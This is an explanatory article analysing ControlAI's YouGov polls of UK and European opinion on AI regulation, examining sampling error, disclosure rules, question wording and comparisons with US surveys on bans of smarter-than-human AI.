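# ControlAI's YouGov polls on AI risk and regulation in the UK

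## Who commissioned the polls, and how were they carried out?

ControlAI is a non-profit campaign group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at most tasks. It has commissioned two polls of UK adults on AI from YouGov, a British polling company, in October 2023 and January 2025. A related YouGov poll covered four other European countries in November 2023. Majorities in both UK polls backed far tighter control of AI than British law provides, including a ban on "smarter-than-human" AI. ControlAI has presented these majorities to journalists and politicians as a public mandate.

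The conclusions we can draw from the polls depend on who chose the questions and whom YouGov surveyed. Knowing that a campaigner paid for a poll, or that YouGov ran it, isn't enough to judge its worth.

### ControlAI and its demands

Andrea Miotti founded ControlAI and is its chief executive. In the UK the group is a company limited by guarantee, a common form for non-profits because it has no shareholders. In the US it is a 501(c)(4), a tax category for non-profits that can lobby freely. ControlAI's *About Us* lists drafting legislation, winning media coverage and influencing policymakers among the group's activities. The group does this work because it believes nobody knows how to control AI vastly more powerful than humans, so building it would risk human extinction.

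Miotti, posting as Andrea (2026), wrote in *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* that the organisation had a team of fewer than 15 people. An entry for ControlAI's Washington office in the lobby register of the Bundestag, the German parliament, lists donations as its main source of funding in 2025.

ControlAI published its first YouGov results on 25 October 2023, a week before the UK government's international summit on AI safety opened at Bletchley Park on 1 November. Campaign for AI Safety (2023), a fellow campaign group, summed up ControlAI's aims at the time as strict limits on AI scaling (the training of ever larger models on ever more computing power) and an international organisation devoted to safety. Campaign for AI Safety also presented the poll as a challenge to the direction the summit was taking. ControlAI soon added a campaign against non-consensual deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made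 images, videos or recordings of real people, made without their consent. It argued that governments should regulate the underlying technology as well as penalise the people who make deepfakes.

By early 2025, Labour was in government and the campaign had changed its pitch. Labour had promised new AI rules before the 2024 election but repeatedly delayed its bill once in office. *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does* (Perrigo, 2025), an article in TIME magazine, reported the second poll and a campaign statement signed by 16 parliamentarians. Miotti told Perrigo that the UK could avoid sweeping regulation on the EU model and adopt "narrow, targeted, surgical" rules for only the most powerful systems.

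*2025 Poll Results* (2025) lists the wide range of "surgical" measures ControlAI was campaigning for: a licensing regime, monitoring of large computing clusters, and bans on AI that could break out of its environment, improve itself recursively or become smarter than humans. ControlAI also wanted the AI Safety Institute (AISI), the government body that tests new models, to become a regulator with legal powers. (The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025.) These rules would affect only a few companies, but the effect on them would be severe, since several leading AI developers say they aim to build smarter-than-human systems.

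YouGov asked the public about nearly every item on this list, so the January 2025 questionnaire largely measured public opinion of ControlAI's own programme.

### The fieldwork

Fieldwork is the period when respondents answer. YouGov collected all the answers online and weighted them to represent adults aged 18 and over in each country. The 2023 sample sizes come from ControlAI's *Poll Results*, the page that accompanied the deepfake campaign, and the 2025 sample sizes come from the later results page. The last column uses the simple formula explained below.

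| Country | Fieldwork | Adults | Simple margin of error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK | 18–19 October 2023 | 2,086 | ±2.1 points |
| France | 21–28 November 2023 | 1,095 | ±3.0 points |
| Germany | 21–28 November 2023 | 1,136 | ±2.9 points |
| Spain | 21–28 November 2023 | 1,110 | ±2.9 points |
| Italy | 21–28 November 2023 | 1,052 | ±3.0 points |
| UK | 16–17 January 2025 | 2,344 | ±2.0 points |

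The UK figure in ControlAI's deepfake campaign comes from YouGov's general AI poll of October 2023, not from a separate poll on deepfakes. ControlAI set this figure, 86% in favour of a ban, beside figures for France, Italy and Spain. *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023), ControlAI's post of 25 October, had already reported the same result, with 5% against. The cross-country comparison therefore combines two surveys about five weeks apart, and the questions leading up to the one on deepfakes may have differed.

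Germany is a small puzzle. ControlAI lists a German sample of 1,136 adults but gives no German result alongside the other three.

### Panels, weighting and margin of error

YouGov draws its samples from an online panel, a pool of people who have signed up to answer surveys. The panel has over 3.3 million UK adults, according to Ofcom's *Understanding misinformation* (2024), the technical report of a survel that the UK communications regulator ran on the same panel. The report describes how YouGov uses the demographic and political information it already holds about members to design a sample that resembles the population, then invites selected people to take part. This lets a pollster question 2,000 people in two days.

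The drawback is that panel members chose to join. The alternative is a random-probability panel, for which researchers select people at random and nobody can volunteer. NatCen's *How does the public feel about artificial intelligence (AI)?* used one in late 2024. The panel's members come from surveys with random samples, such as British Social Attitudes, and some answered by telephone instead of online. Collecting the data took a month. The main problem with random recruitment is that many people decline.

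Weighting partly corrects an unrepresentative sample by counting some respondents more and others less, so that the sample matches the population on chosen traits. For example, if women are 51% of a population but 55% of respondents, each woman counts as 51/55, or about 0.93 of a person, and each man as 49/45, or about 1.09. If 70% of the women and 50% of the men favour a law, support is 61% before weighting and 60.2% after. Pollsters weight on several traits at once, commonly including age, region and past vote.

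Weighting cannot correct for a trait that nobody measured. For example, people who sign up for online surveys may be more at ease with technology than others of the same age, sex and politics. A poll about AI would then lean towards their views, even after careful weighting. Or they may read more news and have seen more warnings about AI, which would skew the results in the opposite direction. Readers cannot tell from ControlAI's summaries whether either happened.

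The margin of error deals with a narrower problem, the luck of the draw. If a pollster picks *n* people purely at random and a share *p* of them give some answer, the 95% margin is

margin = 1.96 × √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

The margin of error is widest when opinion splits evenly, so pollsters usually quote it for *p* = 0.5. For the October 2023 poll that gives 1.96 × √(0.25/2,086), or about ±2.1 percentage points, and for January 2025 1.96 × √(0.25/2,344), or about ±2.0. In 95 out of 100 such random samples, the true figure would lie within that distance of the poll's. The margin is smaller for lopsided answers, such as ±1.5 for the 86% on deepfakes. Because both UK polls carry error, a change of less than about 3 points between them could be chance alone when opinion is near an even split.

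Results from a weighted panel are less certain than this, partly because counting some people more than others reduces the information in a sample. Statisticians call this loss the design effect. For example, YouGov's *Views on AI* (2023) polled 2,000 US citizens and stated a margin of ±2.6 points, where the simple formula gives ±2.2. A purely random sample of about 1,420 people would have the same ±2.6 margin. If the UK polls lost information at the same rate, which is only a guess, their margins would be nearer ±2.5 and ±2.4.

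The rest of the uncertainty comes from who joins the panel and who answers, and no formula captures it. Comparing polls with election results gives a rough idea of its size. After an inquiry into the failure of the polls at the 2015 general election, the British Polling Council, the association of firms that publish polls, introduced a standard warning for polls of voting intention. The current version says that, based on past performance, there is a 9 in 10 chance that a party's true support lies within 4 points of the poll's estimate. For a poll of 2,000 people, the simple formula gives a margin of less than 2 points at the same level of confidence, so the errors in real polls have been about twice as large as the formula implies. There are no elections on AI opinions, so nobody can check ControlAI's figures in the same way, but there is no obvious reason to expect them to be more accurate.

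Breakdowns by party are even less precise. AP-NORC (2025), a US polling centre, reported a margin of error of ±3.9 points for one of its national surveys, including the design effect, but ±5.8 for Democrats and ±6.3 for Republicans. In the October 2023 UK poll, a party whose voters made up a quarter of the sample would have a margin of about ±4.3 points before any design effect. This uncertainty affects ControlAI's claim that opinion hardly differs between parties.

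Sampling error matters much less for the headline results, because it could not plausibly turn 86%, or even 60%, into a minority. Anyone who doubts those majorities has better reason to examine the questions than the sampling.

### Who writes the questions, and what must be published

Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) warn in their review of surveys, *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, that results depend heavily on how a question frames the issue, as well as on sampling and timing. In a commissioned poll, the framing starts with the client, who pays, picks the topics and often brings draft questions. The pollster's researchers then edit the draft, checking that ordinary people can understand each question and that the answer options cover what they might want to say. They may also object to wording that is too slanted. The client approves the final version, the pollster runs it, and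 the client decides which results to announce. A campaign group wants figures it can quote, while a pollster wants future clients and the press to trust it. ControlAI credits YouGov with the figures on its results pages but does not record there who drafted the questions or what YouGov changed.

Outside supervision of this process is light, and it works almost entirely through disclosure. According to LSE's *Rules and practices of political opinion polls*, nearly all the organisations that conduct political polls in the UK belong to the British Polling Council, and YouGov is among them. The British Polling Council's *Overview Of The Rules Of Disclosure* requires any published report of a member's poll to give:

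- the client
- the dates of interviewing
- the method
- the population the sample represents
- the percentages behind the conclusions
- the sample size and area covered

Within two working days, the pollster must also put the data tables on its website or supply them on request. These tables give the exact questions in the order they were asked, every answer option, and the weighted and unweighted number of people in each group. A typical set from YouGov (2023), for a political survey in the same week as ControlAI's first poll, breaks down each answer by past vote, sex, age, region and social grade.

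Private clients can keep their results to themselves, but once they publish any, the pollster must disclose the details behind the published findings. It must also release unpublished findings that cast doubt on them or bear on the same topics. A campaign group therefore can't properly announce a striking answer and withhold the answer to a related question that points the other way. On a natural reading, the rule would also cover the missing German answer on deepfakes, at least for someone who asked for it.

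The British Polling Council's *Making A Complaint* explains that the Council has no remit to police methods, cannot respond to complaints about question wording, and forbids members to use membership as a mark of quality. A badly slanted question complies with the rules as long as the pollster publishes it in full.

ControlAI's own reports vary in how fully they meet the disclosure list. Its post of 25 October 2023 names the client, the pollster and the dates, but omits the sample size and doesn't say that YouGov ran the poll online. It also refers to "voters", although the sample covered all adults. The deepfake page later supplied the missing details, and the 2025 page has all the basic facts. None of the three gives the full wording of any question, which the Council asks for wherever practical.

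The October 2023 post links to the full polling results, but the data tables do not turn up in a web search. This does not prove a breach of the rule, since a pollster may comply by answering requests, but it does make the figures harder to check than those of a comparable survey from the same month. For that survey, the UK government (2023) hired another pollster, Deltapoll, to question 1,090 UK adults and people in eight other countries about AI, and it put the data tables on its website.

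## What did the polls find?

The results come mainly from ControlAI's summaries and press reports. ControlAI always gives the share of people who support a proposal but only sometimes the share who oppose it, which limits what we can conclude from several of the most important answers.

### October 2023

ControlAI published "don't know" shares for two proposals in the first UK poll: registering training runs and regulating the creation of models. The other figures in the last column are 100% minus support and opposition, so they may include neutral answers. A dash means ControlAI gave no figure.

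| Proposal | Support | Oppose | Don't know or neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ban non-consensual deepfakes | 86% | 5% | 9% |
| Hold tech companies liable for harm | 79% | – | – |
| Set up a global AI watchdog | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Prevent AI from rapidly becoming superhuman | 74% | – | – |
| Make companies register large training runs | 74% | 8% | 18% |
| Regulate the creation of AI models | 71% | 9% | 20% |
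| Let government prohibit a model's release | 70% | – | – |
| Let government regulate state-of-the-art AI | 69% | – | – |
| Limit models that we don't understand | 69% | 11% | 20% |
| Ban "smarter-than-human" AI by treaty | 60% | – | – |
| Slow the growth of AI capabilities | 57% | 24% | 19% |

The question on banning deepfakes had the most lopsided result, with about 17 supporters for every opponent. Supporters of a global watchdog outnumbered opponents by about ten to one.

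Several questions dealt with government powers over AI companies. About three-quarters of respondents wanted companies to register large training runs, the long computations that produce models. Nearly as many wanted rules on how companies create models, not only on how people use them. ControlAI pointed out that limits on models we don't understand could apply to many products already on sale, because even AI scientists can't easily explain how today's models work. Respondents who endorsed such limits may not have realised this.

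In the polls, 74% of respondents agreed that public policy should aim to stop AI from rapidly acquiring superhuman abilities. A smaller majority, 60%, wanted policy to prevent superhuman AI outright instead of just delaying it, so at least 14% accepted the first goal but not the second. Support for a treaty banning "smarter-than-human" AI was also 60%, but ControlAI doesn't make clear whether this was a separate question or the same one described differently. It also published no opposition figure, so the public could have split 60–10 or 60–35, a difference that would matter to a politician thinking of backing a ban.

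Slowing down AI is the only proposal known to have sizeable opposition, though supporters still outnumbered opponents by more than two to one. This result is hard to reconcile with the 74% who wanted to stop AI from rapidly becoming superhuman. At least 17% of respondents wanted that but didn't support slowing the growth of AI's capabilities. Some may have been happy for AI to improve quickly up to the human level but no further, and others may just have reacted to the different wording.

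Two-thirds of respondents (66%) agreed that AI is an important issue for public policy, and 72% thought policy should treat it as a dangerous and powerful technology. Only 12% trusted technology CEOs to make decisions about AI in the public interest. ControlAI describes this 12% as having "much or little trust", which must be a mistake, because it also reports that about 80% of each main party's voters had little or no trust. The 12% presumably chose the more trusting answers.

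### Party and referendum vote

ControlAI concluded that opinion on AI policy "is not polarised along party political lines", and the breakdowns it published mostly support this. More than 70% of Conservative, Labour and Liberal Democrat voters wanted to prevent AI from rapidly becoming superhuman. Most also had little or no trust in technology CEOs (78% of Conservative voters, 81% of Labour voters and 83% of Liberal Democrats). The clearest published difference between parties was on whether AI is an important policy issue, with 73% of Labour voters and 63% of Conservatives agreeing that it is. ControlAI reported that a majority of every party's voters supported the treaty, but gave no percentages.

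ControlAI didn't publish the group sizes, but YouGov (2023) published them for a political survey in the same week. Of 1,745 adults in Great Britain, 597 had voted Conservative in 2019, 439 Labour and 149 Liberal Democrat. A sample of 2,086 with the same mix would contain about 710 Conservatives, 520 Labour voters and 180 Liberal Democrats. At those sizes, a 5-point gap between Conservatives and Liberal Democrats on trust could easily be due to chance. The 10-point gap between Conservative and Labour voters on importance is about twice the margin of error for the comparison, so it's probably real.

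The poll also compared people by their vote in the 2016 EU referendum, which ControlAI misdates to 2017. The watchdog had support from 85% of Remain voters and 81% of Leave voters. Support for the treaty was higher among Leave voters, at 69%, than among Remain voters, at 60%.

ControlAI concluded that people's attitudes to the EU don't reliably predict their attitudes to international bodies for AI. That is a fair reading of the watchdog result, where the 4-point gap barely exceeds sampling error. The 9-point gap on the treaty is too large to dismiss, and it is surprising because Leave voters, who had voted to leave an international body, were keener on a new international agreement. Age might explain it, since Leave voters are older on average, but ControlAI published no figures by age.

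The same numbers also tell us something about people who voted neither Remain nor Leave, including those too young to vote in 2016. Support for the treaty was 60% overall, 60% among Remain voters and 69% among Leave voters. An overall figure is an average of its groups, so support among everyone else must have been below 60%. If Remain voters made up 39% of the sample and Leave voters 37%, as in YouGov's political survey, the remaining 24% would have backed the treaty at a rate of about

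(60 − 0.39 × 60 − 0.37 × 69) / 0.24 ≈ 46%

This estimate is rough because the group sizes come from another source and are unweighted, and ControlAI rounded its percentages. It suggests that the treaty may not have had majority support among people who didn't vote in the referendum. Many of them may have answered "don't know" rather than opposing it.

### France, Germany, Italy and Spain

YouGov polled four other European countries in November 2023, while negotiators were trying to finish the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Davies (2023), in *The new EU AI Act is under threat from lobbyists*, reported that talks had paused that month because France, with support from Germany and Italy, opposed binding rules for foundation models, which are large general-purpose models such as the ones behind ChatGPT. The dispute was over whether the law should bind the companies that make these models or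 only the businesses that build products on them.

According to ControlAI's *Polling Shows Europeans Want Legal Requirements for AI Development* (2023), over 80% of respondents in each country thought the Act should hold the creators of AI models wholly or partly responsible for harm. ControlAI doesn't give separate figures for "wholly" and "partly". No more than 6% in any country wanted only distributors to be responsible.

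More than two-thirds in each country also wanted the Act to make creators of foundation models prove that their models are safe, including 78% in Spain. A similar majority supported letting governments disable powerful AI systems that become dangerous. Support for registering training runs ranged from 63% in France to 68% in Germany, below the UK's 74%. Trust in technology CEOs was low, though slightly higher than in the UK, at 19% in France and 28% in Italy, the highest of the four countries.

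ControlAI reported that 77% of respondents in France supported a ban on non-consensual deepfakes and 10% opposed it. The figures were 74% and 12% in Italy, and 82% and 11% in Spain. Opposition in all three countries was at least twice the UK's 5%. The difference in support between France and Italy is small enough to be chance, but the UK's lead over both is too large for that.

The missing German result on deepfakes remains unexplained. The write-up of the AI Act questions shows that the same poll included Germans, so either YouGov didn't ask them about deepfakes or ControlAI left out their answer. On its deepfakes policy page, ControlAI claims strong support in "every country surveyed" but names only the UK, France, Italy and Spain, which fits either explanation.

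### January 2025

The second UK poll asked about more specific rules. The most popular, with 87% support, was what ControlAI calls a safety regime for AI development. Perrigo describes it more precisely as a law requiring developers to prove their systems are safe before releasing them.

Mandatory testing of advanced models by AISI had 82% support, as did laws holding companies accountable for AI-related harm. At the time, AISI couldn't force a company to change a model or keep it off the market. Among respondents, 74% wanted AISI to become a regulator, which would give it such powers. Monitoring of large computing clusters, the banks of chips companies need to train the most powerful models, had 76% support, and a licensing regime had 71%.

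A majority of respondents also supported each of three bans. 75% wanted the law to ban AI that can escape its environment (the computers its developers run it on and the restrictions they place on it). A ban on AI that can make itself smarter or more powerful had 63% support, and a ban on "smarter-than-human" AI had 60%.

Neither ControlAI nor Perrigo gave opposition shares, "don't know" shares or party breakdowns for any of these answers. ControlAI also said that respondents "consistently and decisively" preferred government supervision to the current unregulated approach, but gave no figure.

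### Did opinion change between the polls?

Four subjects appear in both UK polls. To judge whether a change is larger than sampling error, we need the margin for the difference between two polls, which is wider than the margin for either one:

margin = 1.96 × √( *p*(1 − *p*) × (1/2,086 + 1/2,344) )

Here *p* is the average of the two results.

| Subject | October 2023 | January 2025 | Change | Margin for the change |
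| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preventing rapid development of superhuman AI | 74% | 73% | −1 | ±2.6 |
| Banning "smarter-than-human" AI | 60% | 60% | 0 | ±2.9 |
| Holding companies liable for harm | 79% | 82% | +3 | ±2.3 |
| Trusting technology CEOs | 12% | 9% | −3 | ±1.8 |

On this measure, support for preventing or banning superhuman AI stayed level for 15 months. The rise in support for liability and the fall in trust both slightly exceed sampling error, and the fall in trust is the firmer finding. If weighting widened the margins by about a fifth, as in the US example in the previous section, they would be 2.8 points for liability and 2.1 for trust. Rounding adds further doubt, because a published change of 3 points could be a true change of just over 2.

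Even so, calling these changes trends is risky. A trend needs identical questions, ideally in the same order and with the same answer options, and the published descriptions differ in every row. According to ControlAI, the 60% who supported a ban in 2023 were asked about an international treaty, while Perrigo describes the 2025 question as about outlawing development. The 2023 trust question was about CEOs' decisions about AI, but Perrigo's version is about how they act when discussing AI regulation. These may be loose paraphrases of the same questions. If they aren't, a change of 3 points could easily come from the wording alone.

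### Checks are more popular than limits

Apart from the deepfake ban, support in both polls was highest for holding companies responsible for their products and lower for stopping or slowing AI's advance. In the 2025 poll, proof of safety, testing and liability each had more than 80% support, while the bans on self-improving and "smarter-than-human" AI had 63% and 60%. In 2023, liability had 79% support, while the treaty had 60% and slowing AI down had 57%.

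In 2025, support for requiring proof of safety was 27 points higher than support for banning "smarter-than-human" AI, so at least 27% of respondents supported the first without supporting the second. These people may have been willing to accept very powerful AI from a company that could show it was safe. ControlAI thinks nobody currently knows how to make superintelligence safe, so it sees the two policies as close in practice, because a developer who had to prove safety would have to stop. But someone who expects engineers to solve the problem could support the safety law without wanting development to stop.

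The public was reluctant about some bans but not others. The deepfake ban was the most popular proposal of 2023, and in 2025 more people supported banning AI that can escape its environment than supported a licensing regime. Both bans target something that sounds harmful in itself, whereas respondents asked about banning "smarter-than-human" AI had to decide for themselves whether that ability would be dangerous.

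## How much did the wording of the questions matter?

The wording probably inflated some of the majorities in the UK polls, but it is unlikely to have produced the support for safety rules on its own. The 60% support for banning "smarter-than-human" AI depends more on the wording.

The public accounts of both polls only paraphrase the questions, so the effect of the wording can only be judged indirectly. ControlAI's 2023 summary uses "support" for some results and "agree" for others. On registering large training runs, the shares who agreed, disagreed and didn't know add up to 100%, so respondents apparently had no neutral option. YouGov may have shown them a statement and asked whether they agreed with it, a format that YouGov itself warns inflates support.

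### Leading questions and acquiescence bias

A leading question gives a reason for one answer and none for the other. Acquiescence bias is people's tendency to agree with statements put to them, and it is strongest when they have no settled view. YouGov measured the effects of both in two experiments in Britain. In each, it randomly split a sample into three groups and gave each group a different version of the question, so only the wording or chance could explain differences in the answers.

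The first experiment was about leaving the European Convention on Human Rights, a legally complicated treaty that many people have no firm opinion about. The last column below is 100% minus the other two.

| Version of the question | Leave | Stay | Neither or don't know |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agree or disagree: leave, to control who enters the country better | 38% | 41% | 21% |
| Agree or disagree: remain, so that everyone's rights have legal protection | 21% | 61% | 18% |
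| Should the UK withdraw or stay? | 20% | 48% | 32% |

Adding the argument about borders nearly doubled support for leaving. The undecided group was 11 points smaller than in the neutral version, and the group wanting to stay was 7 points smaller. YouGov attributes the whole gap to leading wording. But the two slanted versions were also agree/disagree statements and the neutral one wasn't, so people's tendency to agree with statements may explain part of the gap.

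In the second experiment, YouGov asked whether the government was doing enough to help Ukraine, a subject on which people had firmer views. When the question mentioned only agreement, 22% agreed that the government wasn't doing enough. Adding "or disagree" made little difference (24%). When YouGov instead offered "too little", "too much" and "about the right amount", 17% chose "too little". The agree/disagree format therefore added 5 to 7 points, although some of that may be due to the new middle option.

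AI in 2023 was probably closer to the Convention than to Ukraine. That autumn, YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* reported that just 7% of Britons thought they had a great deal of understanding of what AI is. ControlAI was impressed that so many respondents backed technical proposals when they could have answered "don't know". But acquiescence bias would produce the same pattern, since few people can have had a view on training runs before YouGov asked about them.

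If the wording of the UK polls added 18 points to support, as the argument about borders did, neutral wording would cut support for a global AI watchdog from 78% to 60%, still a majority, and support for banning "smarter-than-human" AI from 60% to 42%. If the wording added only 7 points, 53% would still support the ban. These figures are illustrations, because ControlAI's questions may not have been leading and the size of the effect varies by subject.

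Acquiescence is a poor explanation for the low trust in technology CEOs, because ControlAI's description suggests that respondents rated their trust on a scale rather than agreeing or disagreeing with a statement. Other pollsters got similar answers in the US. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022, later extended) lists an Ipsos poll from June 2023 in which 15% trusted the companies developing AI to do so responsibly and 83% didn't.

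### The "unregulated approach"

The most suspicious wording is in ControlAI's account of the January 2025 poll. ControlAI wrote that respondents compared "the current unregulated approach" with a government-supervised framework "designed to prevent potential dangers", and preferred the second. If YouGov used those phrases, the question was leading, because it mentioned a benefit of supervision but no benefit of the unregulated approach. Respondents had no prompt to consider that supervision might delay useful products, cost public money or drive companies abroad.

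"Unregulated" is also a loaded description. The UK had no comprehensive AI law, but data protection, discrimination and consumer safety laws already applied to companies using AI. A respondent who took the word literally would have thought there were no rules.

A more balanced version might read: "Some people think the government should supervise companies developing advanced AI, because this could prevent serious harm. Others think it should not, because this could slow down useful inventions. Which is closer to your view?" Supervision might well have been the more popular answer with this wording too. But ControlAI published neither the question nor the percentages, so its claim of a "decisive" preference deserves little weight.

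### Criticism of the polls

Few people have criticised these polls by name, and those who did mostly attacked the policy. A columnist at BGR, a technology news site, accepted that 60% of respondents wanted to ban "smarter-than-human" AI but called a ban futile because other countries would build such AI anyway. The columnist did not object to requiring companies to prove their AI is safe.

In a comment on Slashdot's *Most Britons Back Ban on 'Smarter-than-Human' AI Models, Poll Shows*, one reader joked that the ban should start with Wolfram Alpha, a calculation website, because it solves integrals faster than any human. "Smarter-than-human" is ambiguous, since software already beats people at many narrow tasks, while ControlAI has superintelligence in mind. Some respondents may have pictured a better calculator and others a machine that could take over the world. ControlAI's summaries don't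 mention any definition in the question.

Broader criticisms of AI polling also apply here, though they weren't about ControlAI. Diffusion.Au's *UK AI Compass*, a report on British attitudes, criticises polls in its introduction because they tend to stop at whether people are excited or afraid, for AI or against it. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) warns that several organisations polling on AI may have agendas, and singles out the AI Policy Institute as an advocacy group in favour of caution.

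### Similar questions in the United States

The questions closest to ControlAI's came from the AI Policy Institute, a US think tank. According to *Polls & surveys on AI governance, safety and risks*, a list kept by the campaign group PauseAI, Americans polled by the institute backed "an international treaty to ban any 'smarter-than-human' artificial intelligence" by 49% to 20%. They also backed "preventing AI from quickly reaching superhuman capabilities" by 70% to 14%.

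The UK figures were higher, at 60% and 74%. The wider gap, on the treaty, may reflect a real difference in opinion or differences in the samples and exact wording.

The UK results lack a figure for opposition to the treaty, but the US results can be used to estimate it. In the US, 51% didn't support the treaty, and about two-fifths of that group opposed it. If the 40% in the UK who didn't support it divided in the same way, about 16% of the public opposed it. If instead the ratio of supporters to opponents was the same as in the US, about 24% did. On either estimate, supporters well outnumbered opponents on the question as asked.

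This comparison can't show that the wording was fair, because both organisations are campaign groups and would get similarly biased results if they asked the same slanted question. The AI Policy Institute's *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm*, a press release from September 2023, describes the group's core mission as demonstrating that the public has valid concerns about AI and wants regulation.

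### When wording made little difference

Some experiments on AI questions have found much smaller effects than the one on the European Convention. In April 2023, YouGov tested three questions about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, asking each of about a third of a sample of 1,000 US citizens. The plain question got 57% support and 22% opposition. A second version, which cited a letter from more than 1,000 technology leaders who wanted a pause and feared "profound risks", got 61% and 19%. A third version, which added the critics' argument that the letter overstated the risks and threatened valuable research, got 60% and 20%.

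This experiment is the best evidence against the claim that pollsters can get whatever answer they like about AI. With about 333 people in each group, the margin of error for a difference between groups is around 7 points, so an 18-point effect would have been clear, though a smaller one might not have been. All three versions asked whether people would "support or oppose" a pause, so the experiment couldn't measure the effect of agree/disagree statements.

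Timing or question order seems to have mattered more. Earlier that month, YouGov asked 20,810 US adults the version citing the technology leaders and found 69% support, 8 points more than the same wording received in the experiment. The earlier poll took place soon after the leaders published their letter. Before this question, it asked whether AI would overtake human intelligence, whereas the experiment asked about human extinction.

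Most people also support regulation after hearing the case against it. The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland surveyed 1,202 US adults in 2025. They were receptive to the argument that regulation might harm innovation, but a majority still backed each of the five proposals for domestic AI rules. In another survey, the program first briefed 3,610 registered voters on the issues, and 77% then favoured an international agency to regulate large AI projects, compared with 78% support in the UK for ControlAI's proposed watchdog.

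British surveys by organisations that were not campaigning on the issue had similar results. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *International survey of public opinion on AI safety*, the government's Deltapoll survey of October 2023, found wide support for safety testing in all nine countries. Say (2025), in *Survey shows concerns in public attitudes towards AI*, reported on a study of 3,513 UK residents by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, in which 72% said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in 2022.

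### The alternative on offer

The alternatives offered to respondents seem to matter more than the adjectives in the question. In July 2023, YouGov polled 1,001 US voters for the AI Policy Institute and asked in several ways about slowing AI. According to AI Impacts, 62% agreed that it would be good if progress stopped or slowed significantly, and 72% preferred slowing down to developing AI more quickly. After being given brief arguments, 82% preferred going "slowly and deliberately" to speeding up.

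Public First, a British polling company, had given Americans a middle option in a poll that March. In that poll, 33% wanted to slow AI down, 39% wanted to continue at about the same pace, and 11% wanted to accelerate. The 57% who favoured slowing AI in ControlAI's poll may therefore include people who would have been content with the current pace.

The same people can appear to contradict themselves. In the AI Policy Institute's *AIPI Survey* of 1,053 Americans, 50% agreed that it would be good if AI progress stopped or slowed significantly, 33% disagreed and 17% weren't sure. A later question offered only "faster" or "slower", and 83% chose "slower". Those who had agreed or been unsure made up only 67% of the sample, so at least 16% must have disagreed with the first statement and then chosen "slower", perhaps because they wanted a mild slowdown or because "about the same" wasn't available.

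The most useful test for ControlAI's proposed ban comes from the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely US voters in June 2026. Its forced-choice questions asked respondents to pick between two competing positions or say they weren't sure. The ban in these questions would prohibit systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe.

| Question | For the restriction | Against it or for the alternative | Not sure |
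| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agree or disagree: no smarter-than-human AI until companies can demonstrate control | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| Temporary ban or no regulation? | 63% | 17% | 20% |
| Temporary ban or mandatory safety standards? | 21% | 66% | 13% |

The ban beat no regulation by 46 points but lost to safety standards by 45. Mandatory standards also beat no regulation, by 78% to 8%. The institute concludes that people who supported the ban were rejecting a lack of rules more than they were calling for prohibition.

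The institute has its own interest in showing a large majority for regulation, and its wording may have helped the standards option, which was described as preventing people from using AI to make bioweapons and preventing AI from evading human control. The institute also reports that support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight framings, but these covered different policies, so the range reflects differences in substance as well as wording. Still, slanted wording is unlikely to explain the whole 42-point fall in support for a ban when the alternative changed.

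ControlAI's published results don't include a choice between safety rules and a ban, so its 60% measures how many people would accept a ban. The number who would prefer a ban to strict safety rules could be much smaller. A US poll by the Future of Life Institute, another campaign group, offered a range of options for AI at the level of human experts. In that poll, 17% said that nobody should ever develop it, while 40% wanted development halted until it was proven safe.

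British polling shows a similar gap between disliking a goal of AI research and wanting to ban the research. In a 2024 survey by Public First, 21% of UK adults thought that trying to create superintelligence was a good idea, yet more people opposed a ban on new AI research than supported one. The two answers are compatible because a research ban would also stop work on medicine and other uses that people like. But they suggest that a campaigner could use the same survey to portray the public as either cautious or permissive, depending on which answer they quoted.

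Unease about AI has persisted in UK polls regardless of who pays for them. Diffusion.Au's *UK Compass* describes a December 2025 survey of 2,911 UK adults, for which YouGov collected the data. It found that 69% were concerned about AI and 65% thought it was moving too fast. Neither figure measures how many would choose a ban over tighter rules.

### Support for rules and belief in extinction

ControlAI's summaries of the polls give no figure for how many respondents share its belief that superintelligence could cause human extinction. Other surveys suggest that far fewer people hold this belief than support regulation. In YouGov's 2023 tracker, 17% put AI among the most likely causes of human extinction. In a US survey by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, 4% chose AI as the most likely cause from a list of five threats and "some other cause", according to AI Impacts. When YouGov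 asked Britons in autumn 2023 what AI brought to mind, 50% chose its impact on everyday life, such as jobs and society, far more than the share who chose its risk to humanity's survival.

Asking people how worried they are produces much higher numbers. In the US poll that tested the pause questions, 46% were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. But 66% were that concerned about nuclear weapons, and AI came fifth of nine possible causes. Only 43% had expressed concern when YouGov asked earlier about human extinction from any cause, a figure that should have been at least as high as the one for AI alone. Naming a threat seems to have made some people worry about it.

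Estimates of probability are even less stable. AI Impacts compared two US surveys from 2023 in which the median respondent put the chance of extinction from AI at 1% in one and 15% in the other. Public First, which got the lower figure, offered six answers, of which 1% was the third-lowest. Many respondents probably had no number in mind and were influenced by the options.

People can want strict rules for reasons other than fear of extinction. They may worry about deepfakes, fraud or losing their jobs, or distrust AI companies. They may also expect companies to test powerful products before selling them, as they do with medicines. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is negligible could sincerely support most of ControlAI's list.

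People can also support regulating AI without thinking about it often. Fewer than 1% of Americans named AI as the most important political issue in 2023, whereas 66% of UK respondents agreed that it was an important issue when asked about it in ControlAI's poll. Only the first question required people to weigh AI against issues such as the cost of living and health care. Similarly, most people would want inspectors to close a filthy restaurant kitchen, though hardly anyone would call restaurant hygiene the country's biggest problem.

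AI may have become more prominent since then, and in the AI Policy Institute's 2026 survey 74% of US voters expected it to become a more important political issue. In 2023, though, AI was a low priority for voters. This fitted ControlAI's argument that neither main party would alienate many of its voters by adopting AI safety policies, but it also meant that few people were likely to switch their vote to a party that did.

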